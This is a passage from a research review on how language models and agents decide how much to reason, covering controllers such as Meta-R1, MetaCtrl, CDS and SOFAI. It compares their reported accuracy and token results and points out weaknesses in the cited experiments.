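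*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) measured thinking more directly than response times do. People moved a cartoon spider along a web for three steps, collecting gains and losses that were hidden at the start. Before moving, they could click on a position to reveal its value, but each click made them wait three seconds. The clicks stood in for steps of planning, so the researchers could see what people chose to consider and when they stopped.

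In the first experiment, the 95 people analysed scored 0.92 points a round below the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 above the score for random clicking. They also changed their approach to suit the task. When large gains and losses could appear only at the start of a path, people tended to compare the starts of different paths. When the extremes could appear only at the end, they followed one path through to its end, or usually looked at the end first if the rules let them click anywhere. The optimal model predicted their clicks better than combinations of familiar rules of thumb in seven of the eight environments.

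Their planning was imperfect. When it made no difference where they started, people preferred to work forwards from the spider. When deciding whether to stop, they also gave too little weight to how far the best path was ahead of the next best. And the conditions were favourable, with small webs, immediate feedback, plenty of practice and no need to remember what they had found. Clicking may also have changed how they planned.

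The study also shows why the regress is a practical problem. Moving the spider involves 17 possible states, but choosing what to reveal involves over four billion, so working out the ideal way to plan is far harder than the original task. People clearly don't do that calculation between clicks. A one-step approximation did poorly at both earning points and predicting what people did. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may learn good planning strategies from experience, though they can't explain how the learning happens so fast.

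They also argue that nobody can decide in advance how much to plan or in which direction. A good planner adjusts both as partial results arrive, for instance by dropping a path after finding a large loss near its start. Ho and colleagues' traveller also leaves some of the planning for later. Both studies support the idea that people control their own thinking, but neither supports making all the decisions about it before the thinking starts.

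### Putting a price on a chain of thought

De Sabbata and colleagues took an early step from these models of people to language models. Their training method, RaM, weighs the benefit of a chain of thought against its length. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a chain $z$ of length $l(z)$, the reward is

$$R=\log \pi(y\mid z,x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the answer, and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each token. The model writes four chains for each training question. The method keeps those with an above-average reward for that question, trains the model on them, and repeats this for five rounds. The questions cover school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

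The reward resembles the value of computation but differs in two ways. The formula estimates a benefit before the thinking happens, whereas RaM scores a finished chain against a known answer. RaM also compares each chain only with the others for the same question, so the term for answering without reasoning is identical for all four and cancels out. In effect, training favours short chains that lead to the right answer. The model learns a habit, so it doesn't have to calculate the value of computation when it answers a new question.

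De Sabbata and colleagues compared RaM with STaR, a similar method that keeps reasoning chains that lead to the right answer, whatever their length. They tested both on two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Models trained with RaM wrote 23–32% fewer tokens than those trained with STaR and were slightly more accurate. The researchers then checked whether the models had learned to adjust their reasoning to the question or just to write less on every question. They called a question easy if the original model had answered it correctly without reasoning, and hard if it hadn't.

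| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, STaR | 47.4% | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| 3 billion, RaM | 50.1% | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion, STaR | 61.9% | 202 | 130 | 35.9% |
| 8 billion, RaM | 63.5% | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

The smaller model did become more selective, but the larger model shortened its chains on easy questions by the same proportion as STaR did. It was briefer everywhere, which saves money but isn't better judgement about when to think. This doesn't fit De Sabbata and colleagues' claim that RaM taught adaptive reasoning in general. On a separate test of general knowledge, the larger model scored 36.4% with RaM and 40.2% with STaR. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the difference may be chance, but it could also be a sign that the learned habit suits unfamiliar questions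 less well.

De Sabbata and colleagues describe later work by Arora and Zanette (2025), who took models that already write long chains of reasoning and added a length penalty to the reward for correct answers in mathematics. They also point to systems such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which let the user decide how much the model reasons. Separate controllers, such as MetaCtrl and the one at Meta, also have to save enough computation to make up for their own overhead.

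De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test RaM on agents, whose other actions often use more resources than generating a token. They suggest adding a penalty for tool use to the reward. For the coding agent, the reward would then penalize running a slow set of tests as well as thinking about the result. It still wouldn't directly penalize choosing a poor approach, which a model would learn to avoid only through its effect on the answer.

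## Which decisions would a planning layer make, and when can it make them?

A complete thinking plan for the averaging bug would contain eight decisions. An agent that has read only the bug report can make a few of them well. For the others, it needs information it can get only by reading the code or trying something.

| Decision | What the agent needs to know | Does the bug report supply it? |
|---|---|---|
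| Classify the task and judge its difficulty | The symptom, the code and this model's record on similar bugs | Only the symptom |
| Deliberate or answer at once | Whether a quick patch works | No |
| Set the effort | How much of the problem is still unsolved | A rough guess at most |
| Choose an approach | Where the fault might be | Enough for a first choice |
| Split the work | Which parts of the code share the fault | No |
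| Name likely errors and checks | Which inputs the function must handle, and what the patch changes | Some of the inputs |
| Set conditions for changing course | What a failing approach would look like | Mostly |
| Stop | The test results and any remaining doubts | No |

### Judging the task before starting

The symptom is enough to classify the bug as a wrong calculation rather than a crash. The difficulty of the fix is harder to judge, because the bug report would be the same whether the fault was in a single divisor or in a loading routine that the rest of the program depends on.

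Meta-R1, Dong and colleagues' system, makes both judgements first. It adds a small language model as the meta level above a larger reasoning model. In the planning stage, the small model writes out the problem's givens, goal and constraints, then labels the problem easy, medium or hard. The label sets a limit on how long the larger model can reason and determines which of three strategies it uses: a full chain of thought, a chain of very short notes, or no written thinking.

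Dong and colleagues argue that judging a problem's difficulty is fairly easy even when solving it is hard. Their own test partly supports this. They asked two small models to rate the difficulty of problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The models got the general order right but didn't separate the three difficulty levels sharply.

Even a planner with better judgment would lack some of the information it needs before the model starts. It could learn from past results which problems are hard for a particular model. But *MetaCtrl* points out that the need for more reasoning also falls once the model has found a promising path, and the planner can't know in advance when that will happen.

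### Trying a quick answer first

A system can decide whether to deliberate by first producing an answer quickly and then checking it. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI). A fast solver always runs first, using past experience to produce an answer, and gives a confidence estimate. A separate metacognitive agent then uses that estimate and the solver's record to decide whether the answer is good enough. If it is, or if there is no time for anything else, the system uses it. If the task needs a fully correct answer and the fast one isn't, the agent calls a slow solver. If a partly correct answer is acceptable, the agent first compares the slow solver's expected improvement with the resources it would use, much like a value-of-computation estimate.

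The coding agent could do the same by writing the obvious patch, running the tests and deliberating only if they fail.

Fabiano and colleagues tested SOFAI on 600 problems from six standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks. The fast solver was a language model trained to write action plans, and the slow solver was a conventional search program. The metacognitive agent simulated each fast plan to see how many goals it achieved. (These solvers write action plans, but the choice between them is a decision about thinking.)

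| System | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward (slow) alone | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.1 s |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.7 s |
| LPG (slow) alone | 100% | 45.5% | 0.7 s |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.4 s |

The combination clearly helped with Fast Downward, which often ran out of time on hard problems. LPG solved every problem by itself and was quicker than the "fast" solver, so SOFAI's only advantage over it was shorter plans. In a second experiment, the systems navigated a grid with hidden penalties. Fabiano and colleagues say SOFAI beat both solvers on path length, penalties and time, but their table shows this only for penalties. The slow solver found shorter paths, and the fast solver took less time.

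SOFAI had an exact check in the planning test, because a simulator can be used to verify whether a plan works. But a coding agent's tests may not cover the column with no entries. On a question that has no test, the agent may have little evidence except the fast solver's confidence.

### Setting the effort along the way

MetaCtrl makes decisions about effort after reasoning has begun. Its controller is a model with 4 billion weights. The reasoning model writes an opening passage on its own, then the system pauses it at the ends of paragraphs. At each pause, the controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions: continue, be more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or stop and answer. Every action except "continue" adds a short instruction to the text, which contains no hint about the solution.

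The controller learns by reinforcement learning from several attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer earns −1, whatever its length. A correct answer that took $L$ tokens earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5\,\frac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts. If three correct attempts took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they would earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile only if the answer is right.

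Before training, the controller almost always instructed the model to hurry. On the hardest MATH-500 problems it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time, and training raised this to 77.2%. Although it received no difficulty labels, it also learned to intervene more on easy problems, where it chose "stop" 15.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% on the hardest.

An early estimate can also be a starting point for later ones. Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a language model to score each task from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or finding the relevant information. The system, CDS, keeps the four highest. In each round, an evaluator reads the work so far and estimates how uncertain it is and whether it contradicts itself or is going in circles. The system then sets the effort, a controller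 writes the next instruction, a worker carries it out, and an assessor estimates how much of each demand remains. The effort score is

$$E = 0.45\,d_{\max} + 0.25\,\bar d + 0.15\,(5u) + 0.15\,(5r)$$

where $d_{\max}$ and $\bar d$ are the largest and average remaining demands, $u$ is uncertainty and $r$ is the risk of contradiction or looping, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose the averaging bug starts with a largest demand of 3 and an average of 2.5. CDS always starts with $u=0.5$ and $r=0$, so $E$ is 2.35 and the effort level is 2 out of 5. If a patch then fails in a way the diagnosis can't explain, the largest demand might rise to 4, the average to 3, $u$ to 0.8 and $r$ to 0.4. $E$ becomes 3.45, and the level rises to 3. The largest demand has the most weight, so one serious unsolved difficulty keeps the effort level up even when the rest of the work is nearly done.

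### Choosing an approach and dividing the work

Early systems chose the approach in advance. In *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) gave a model a list of general reasoning methods, such as breaking a problem into parts or questioning assumptions. The model selected the methods that suited a type of task, adapted them to it, and arranged them into a structure of steps, which it then filled in for each problem. Because the model built the structure only once for each type of task, the method added little computation per problem. The paper reported gains of up to 32% over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

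A structure like this for debugging might include tracing the data and testing unusual inputs. The agent couldn't use it to decide whether to start with the averaging function or the loading code, because it would be the same for every bug. Scoville and colleagues also describe Meta-Reasoning Prompting, a 2024 technique that picks a reasoning method for each task but still makes that choice only once per task.

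The CDS controller can choose a new approach every round and describes it in its own words, for example "follow one missing entry from the file to the divisor". This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. One of Scoville and colleagues' sample instructions specifies which algebraic substitution to make, which expression to simplify and what to maximise. A controller that writes this is already solving the problem, so an improvement may come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from better planning. MetaCtrl's controller can't give the worker part of a solution, because it only chooses among four fixed actions.

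An agent usually has to diagnose a problem before it can divide the work. One worker can fix a wrong divisor, but if the loading code turns missing entries into zeros, other functions may be affected too, and the agent could have separate workers examine them. In CDS, a high effort score prompts the controller to consider breaking the problem down, so this can happen several rounds into a task.

### Checking, changing course and stopping

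An agent can plan some checks from the bug report alone, because it can foresee that a column might have no entries, or might contain real zeros that the function has to count. Other checks depend on the patch. If the patch changes a shared loading function, the agent should test the other places that use that function, which it couldn't have known to do at the start.

Meta-R1 prepares its checks in advance and decides during reasoning when to run them. It monitors how often certain words appear. "Let" and "assume" tend to appear in derivations, which may contain factual mistakes, while "wait" and "alternatively" tend to appear when the model is changing its approach. If either group becomes too frequent, a small model checks that passage for contradictions, broken constraints, misused theorems and miscalculations, or for signs that the reasoning is stuck, repetitive or switching approach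 too often. The system also runs a full check if too much text has gone by without one. When a check finds an error, the system inserts the small model's advice directly into the larger model's chain of thought. Counting words is a crude way to monitor reasoning, since a model can make a confident mistake without writing "wait".

CDS instead has its evaluator write a new list of checks and missing facts each round. The agent fixing the average could add "test a column with no entries" as soon as it had a patch that divides by the number of entries present.

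Before starting work, an agent can set a condition for changing course, such as returning to the diagnosis if two patches fail the same test. Setting this condition doesn't require knowledge of the code, but applying it does, because two failures might mean that the diagnosis is wrong or that both patches contained the same typo.

Of these decisions, when to stop depends most on the work already done. Meta-R1 describes a final stage that ends the reasoning when it reaches the limit set by the difficulty label. The system inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished and makes the model answer. Dong and colleagues name this stage after Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means accepting a solution that is good enough, but their rule doesn't assess the solution. CDS stops when its evaluator judges the task solved, or after 12 rounds.

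Strong general-purpose models can be poor at judging when another model should stop reasoning. In the MetaCtrl experiments, several of them served as controllers for a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, which scored 85.2% on MATH-500 without a controller. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, the reasoning model used 53.6% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell to 76.4%. The small trained controller cut tokens by 42.5% and raised accuracy to 88.0%. The large models had no training for the job, so the result mainly shows that being good at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model good at this judgement.

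### What early and late decisions contribute

Dong and colleagues tested Meta-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, using reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and token use fell by 24% to 33%. With the 14-billion-weight model, they also tested the effect of removing each stage in turn.

| Version | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
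|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Meta-R1 | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning beforehand | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| Without checks during reasoning | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
| Without forced stopping | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

Planning beforehand mostly saved tokens. Removing it raised token use by 42% on the easier set and 14% on the harder one, and barely changed accuracy. Checking during reasoning used a few extra tokens and contributed more to accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small, but the pattern fits the information available at each point. A rough label is enough to avoid long deliberation on a school arithmetic problem, but a mistake can't be found until there is some reasoning to examine.

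The MetaCtrl results cover four sets of mathematics and science questions for each reasoning model. Only the first model was used in training the controller.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
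| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

For comparison, TALE, a method that sets a token budget from the question, cut tokens by 26.0% on Qwen3-8B and 17.5% on Qwen3-14B, and accuracy fell slightly on both. This is consistent with the claim that the question alone gives too little information about the effort needed. But TALE relies on prompting, while MetaCtrl has a trained controller, so the two methods differ in more than when they decide. A fairer test would train one controller to decide from the question alone and another to decide during reasoning. MetaCtrl's gains also depend on a well-chosen reward. Doubling the bonus for brevity lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 82.0%, below the score without any controller.

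CDS makes extra model calls to raise accuracy, and Scoville and colleagues list the added tokens and delay as a limitation. They tested it on contest mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They also tested a version that dropped the demand scores and always used maximum effort, but kept the evaluator, controller and repeated rounds.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | CDS without demand scores | Complete CDS |
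|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 69.9% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.8% | 70.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.9% | 68.2% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

The demand scores added less than one point for each model, so nearly all of the improvement came from working in rounds and evaluating progress. The gap between CDS and a direct answer also looks inflated, because GPT-5.4 solved only 5% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, when it answered directly. That is strangely low for such a model at a medium reasoning setting.

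### How products make these choices

Developers of commercial models have to make the same decisions for requests they've never seen. One method is a router, which sends each request to one of several models. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools required and whether the user had asked the system to think hard. All of this information is available before the model starts to answer.

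Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. It can also think between tool calls, so a coding agent can give more thought to a failed test than to opening a file. Developers influence these decisions through an effort setting. At "low", the model skips thinking on simple tasks; at "high", it almost always thinks; and at "max", it always thinks, with no limit on depth.

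Anthropic's *Effort*, another guide, describes the effort setting as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget, so the model still does some thinking on hard problems at low effort. It recommends starting at the second-highest level, "xhigh", for coding with Claude Opus 4.7, and warns that "max" can lead to overthinking on some tasks. The setting affects actions as well as thinking. At lower effort, the model tends to make fewer tool calls, so the coding agent might run fewer tests.

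A harness could change the effort level during a task, but Anthropic's service could then no longer reuse its saved processing of earlier text. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep one level for a whole conversation and to add a phrase such as "Please think hard before responding" to individual messages that need it. As a result, the developer chooses the general level before the bug report arrives, and the model makes the finer decisions during the work.

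Developers have less control over whether newer models think at all. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that thinking is on by default in Claude Opus 5, and that the service rejects requests to turn it off at the highest effort levels. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Opus 5*, lists thinking as "always on" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The default effort is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so the same request can start at a different effort level depending on the model.

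### When the first judgement is wrong

If a planning layer misjudges the type or difficulty of a task, the mistake can affect every decision that follows. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem within a chain of thought, where small early errors grow until they produce a wrong answer. In a planning layer, the first error may also weaken the checks that should catch it.

Suppose Meta-R1's small model labels the averaging bug easy when the fault is really in the loading code. The system then uses a strategy with little or no written thinking and a low length limit, so the larger model is less likely to discover that the task is hard, and may be cut off just as it begins to. Similarly, if the small model leaves "the column may be empty" out of its list of constraints, a later check of the patch against that list will miss a failure on an empty column. CDS has a comparable weakness because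 it keeps measuring only the four demands that scored highest at the start, although its evaluator can still name a missing fact or a new check outside those four.

Overestimating a task's difficulty has different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose 20 of 100 bugs are hard and the planner labels each kind correctly 90% of the time. It treats eight easy bugs as hard, which wastes computation, and two hard bugs as easy, which may leave them unfixed. Labelling doubtful cases as hard would catch more of the hard bugs but waste more computation on easy ones. A system can also start with little computation and use more when a check fails, as SOFAI does, but the check has to be reliable enough to detect a bad answer.

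Scoville and colleagues describe a case in which the monitoring was wrong for a while. The task was to write a program that finds the fewest moves needed to swap two pieces on a network without a collision. CDS treated the task as a textbook problem and wrote a complete program using the standard algorithm. Its estimates of uncertainty and remaining demand fell almost to zero, although the algorithm was wrong for this task. In the next evaluation, CDS tested some unusual networks and found one where the algorithm failed. Its uncertainty estimate rose to 0.8, and it abandoned the program and eventually found a correct method. If CDS had stopped when the remaining demand was near zero, it would have submitted the wrong program.

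## Does a separate controller improve an agent's results?

Controllers such as *MetaCtrl* and Meta-R1 steer a single chain of thought. Dahal and colleagues tested whether an agent that directs many workers gets better results when a separate reasoning process makes its control decisions.

### Four stages and a memory

The controller works in cycles of four stages: assess, propose, evaluate and dispatch. Each stage is a separate run of the model that has its own instructions and starts with only the information the harness passes to it.

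Suppose a worker on the averaging bug has just returned a patch that corrects the divisor. In the assess stage, the controller reads the patch and updates its written account of the run to say that the patch works on the reported column but hasn't been tested on an empty one. On tasks with a single answer, it also labels each new attempt as likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed. In the propose stage, it lists possible next steps, such as testing an empty column, inspecting the loading code or submitting the patch. The harness hides how much of the budget remains during this stage, so that the controller doesn't drop a good idea too early because it would use a lot of the budget. In the evaluate stage, the controller sees the remaining budget, weighs each proposal's likely gain against how much of the budget it would use, and decides what to run and with how many workers. It estimates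 the value of computation in words, without a formula. In the dispatch stage, it writes the workers' instructions and attaches any earlier results they need.

A cycle uses at least four model calls before any worker starts. On the tests where a worker is a single call, an agent that used one worker per cycle would use at least 80% of its model calls on control.

The memory stores every worker's output and any notes the controller writes for itself. Each stage receives a list of titles and can open any entry. Between cycles, the controller carries forward only its short summary of the run. It can't write the final answer, so it must submit a worker's output.

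For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers and call limit. It can also choose which earlier results each worker sees. However, it picks each action in a single call, and it runs as one long conversation that contains all the workers' outputs, so it has no memory tools.

### Results at large and small budgets

The tests used four benchmarks. IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 olympiad-style proofs, marked with partial credit. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles about transforming coloured grids, and LongCoT-mini has 507 long problems in subjects such as logic, chemistry and chess. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not inspect, and has to rebuild the program from scratch. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes, averaged over 200 programs. Agents had 100 model calls per problem on the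 first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench.

Each cell gives the score with direct control, then with the four-stage controller.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

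The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 4,000 times, so the effect is probably real. Its size is less certain. Four gains are between 6.7 and 9.2 points, and the other eight are between 0.4 and 3.4. Opus 4.8's gain on ARC-AGI-2 is three puzzles. Dahal and colleagues say that the results don't establish that every difference is significant.

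These results also come from the largest budgets. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, the four-stage controller scored 56.6% at 400 calls, against 62.7% for direct control. It led only when the allowance reached 1,200 calls, scoring 67.2% against 65.3%. With GPT-5.5, the controller was also slightly behind at 400 calls, but it rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the allowance grew, while direct control stayed near 64%. On a short run, deliberation can use more computation than its benefit justifies, as the theory of metareasoning predicts.

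### Finding an answer and submitting it

An agent can fail because it never finds a correct answer, or because it finds one and submits something else. Dahal and colleagues separate these with a formula. If $\mathcal{C}$ means that a correct answer appears somewhere in the run, and $\mathcal{S}$ means that the agent submits a correct answer, then

$$\Pr(\mathcal{S})=\Pr(\mathcal{C})\,\Pr(\mathcal{S}\mid\mathcal{C})$$

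The success rate is the product of two factors, coverage and selection. Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 bugs, some worker writes a correct patch for 70 of them, and the agent submits a correct patch for 56 of those 70. Coverage is 0.7, selection is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.56. Trying more approaches might raise coverage to 0.8, which would raise the success rate to 0.64 if selection stayed the same. But more attempts also produce more wrong patches to choose from. If selection fell to 0.7, the success rate would still be 0.56 despite the extra attempts.

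The four-stage controller's main improvement was in coverage, the share of runs containing a correct answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, coverage rose by 20 percentage points on the proofs and by 10 on LongCoT-mini. The final score on LongCoT-mini rose by 9.2 points, so better coverage could account for nearly all of that gain. Coverage probably rose partly because the controller made more use of earlier work. On the proofs with Gemini, its workers produced about twice as many outputs as direct control's workers, but it passed earlier outputs to later workers about ten times as often. Direct control could have done this through the same interface but mostly didn't.

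Selection depends partly on recognising good work. To measure this, Dahal and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and counted how often the correct answer got the higher confidence rating. Guessing would give 50%. On the proofs with Gemini, the figure was 55% for the workers' ratings of their own answers and 88% for the controller's verdicts. With GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, the two figures were almost the same.

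Better judgement didn't always lead to a better final choice. The researchers compared each agent's submission with a random pick from the answers at the end of its longest lines of work. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the controller beat the random pick by 11 points and direct control beat it by 3. But on LongCoT-mini, the two margins were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control's was slightly larger with Gemini. The measure is hard to interpret because each agent chooses from its own candidates, and a weaker set leaves more room to beat a random pick.

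Direct control did better than a separate controller on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, but worse in every other subject. After a preliminary look at some of the runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that the controller kept reconsidering answers that were already correct. In their terms, this would be a failure of selection, and more computation could make it worse.

The researchers couldn't do the same analysis for ProgramBench because they had no way to grade the unfinished programs, so it's unclear how the controller achieved its largest gain on coding.

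### What the comparison leaves open

The two agents differ in at least three ways: the stages, the short account of the run, and the memory. Dahal and colleagues changed all of these together and acknowledge that they can't tell which one matters. The short account, rather than the stages, could plausibly explain the difference in results. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, direct control's history grew to over a million characters, while the four-stage controller's account stayed in the thousands to tens of thousands. Language models often have trouble finding information in very long inputs. Giving direct control a summary of its own history would test this explanation without adding planning stages.

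If the assess stage wrongly records in the short account that the loading code is fine, later workers may never look at that code, even though the evidence is still in memory.

The prompts also contain different instructions about stopping. On tasks with a single answer, the controller's assess prompt includes the instruction "Default to CONTINUE". On ProgramBench, the controller should stop only when it has dealt with every missing, broken or unverified feature and no proposal would help much. Direct control's only instruction about stopping is to finish when the implementation is ready. This may partly explain why direct control with GPT-5.5 used only about 216 of its 1,200 calls (18%). The 7.8-point gain on ProgramBench therefore comes from comparing a long run with a short one. Persistence alone doesn't explain everything, because with Opus 4.8 direct control doubled its use from 376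 to 768 calls as its allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points. The comparison would still have been fairer if direct control had been given the same instructions about stopping.

Allowing two systems the same number of calls doesn't make their costs equal, because one call may read a short account and another a million characters. Dahal and colleagues make no claim about efficiency, speed or performance at the same cost.

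Direct control also assigns work to separate workers, so the main comparison is between an elaborate controller and a simple one. A better test of separation itself is to compare both controllers with the ordinary coding agents on ProgramBench, which decide what to do next as they work. With GPT-5.5, Codex scored 58.0%, direct control 63.7% and the four-stage controller 71.5%. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code scored 65.5% and direct control 65.3%, so a simple separate controller didn't improve the result. These comparisons are less closely matched than the main one. Dahal and colleagues turned off or restricted the built-in tools of Codex and Claude Code and gave them a single tool for running commands, so the scores may not reflect how the products normally perform.

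The paper is dated 30 September 2026, and there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet.

### Turning confidence into decisions

A controller can be much simpler than this. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one around two self-reported scores. Before working on a problem, the model rates its "feeling of knowing" from 0 to 1. After each attempt, it gives a "judgment of learning", which here means its confidence in the answer. Both terms come from the psychology of memory that Nelson and Narens helped to develop.

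Cao and colleagues asked nine models for these numbers on 100 questions. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were unsure. The harness is meant to link effort to confidence. A small classifier, fitted to the model's results on the 100 questions, uses both numbers to decide whether to accept the current answer or try again, up to four attempts in total.

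Each new attempt receives the earlier answers and the model's reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts at the end, a separate model call picks one. It is given the reasoning but not the confidence scores, because the scores varied little between attempts at the same problem. They were much more useful for deciding which problems needed more work than for deciding which answer was right.

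In one example, the question was in which modern Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. The model reported a feeling of knowing of 0.30 and, after its first attempt, a confidence of 0.18. It made four attempts and named a different province each time, so a majority vote would have been tied. The final call chose the correct province, Nam Dinh.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HLE-Verified (expert-level questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and R-Bench-V (questions about images). The results below pool all three.

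| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine: criticise the answer and revise it | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, a scoring model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a language model reads all and answers | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence-based harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than the four-attempt methods and cost a little over half as much. About 60% of its lead over the best of them came from the image questions. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 84.3% and the best four-attempt method 83.4%. On HLE-Verified, the scores were 60.0% and 57.0%. (Cao and colleagues report using all 668 HLE-Verified questions, but the final accuracy of all six methods they ran on that benchmark is a whole percentage, which would be an odd coincidence with so many questions.)

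The harness helped most on questions where the model had low confidence in its first answer, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%. On high-confidence questions, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

A smaller experiment on 100 questions tested whether the confidence signals were responsible for the gain. The full harness answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 44.0% for a single attempt and 45.7% for a version that retried at random with the same average number of attempts. The difference between the harness and random retries, about one question in 100, is too small to support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the gain doesn't come simply from trying more often. The margin of error on the full harness's score runs from 37% to 57%. The signals did contain useful information: when the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was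 random. Most of the benefit may therefore come from saving money by stopping when the first attempt is likely to be right.

Removing the estimate made before solving lowered the score to 45.0%, and removing the confidence judgement made afterwards lowered it to 42.0%. The differences are again small, but they agree with the other evidence that judgements made after some work are more informative.

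The approach may not transfer to other models. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose raw signals and combined score passed every reliability check, and Cao and colleagues ran the full harness only on that model. They also didn't test it on agents that carry out long tasks.

### Controllers against simply trying again

A simple way to use extra computation is to make several independent attempts and then choose or combine the answers. Any controller that makes many calls should have to beat this baseline using the same amount of computation. Dahal and colleagues didn't include this comparison, but other researchers have tested similar controllers against the baseline.

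In *ATLAS* (2026), Qin, Cao and Xie, who all also worked on the confidence-based harness, gave Sonnet 4.6 a controller that can request another independent attempt or stop and write the final answer. They compared it with a version of Self-Refine that always completes its full set of revisions. Self-Refine scored 58.0% on HLE-Verified and the controller 56.0%, and both scored 82.3% on LiveCodeBench. They report that the controller made far fewer calls, so its advantage was in efficiency. They attribute the accuracy it did gain to how well it combined the attempts rather than to its decisions about when to stop. Cao and colleagues left this stronger version of Self-Refine out of their comparison for the confidence-based harness, which would still have been ahead, but by only two points on each benchmark.

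In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) matched costs more carefully by setting the number of independent attempts for the simpler methods so that every method cost about the same per problem. Their controller can request a new attempt in a direction it specifies, have a worker compare several answers and write a better one, or propose an answer for a verifier to try to refute.

| Benchmark and model | Single attempt | Pick the best of several | Combine several in one call | Controller |
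|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 37.3% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| HLE-Verified, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 53.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| HLE-Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | 78.7% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

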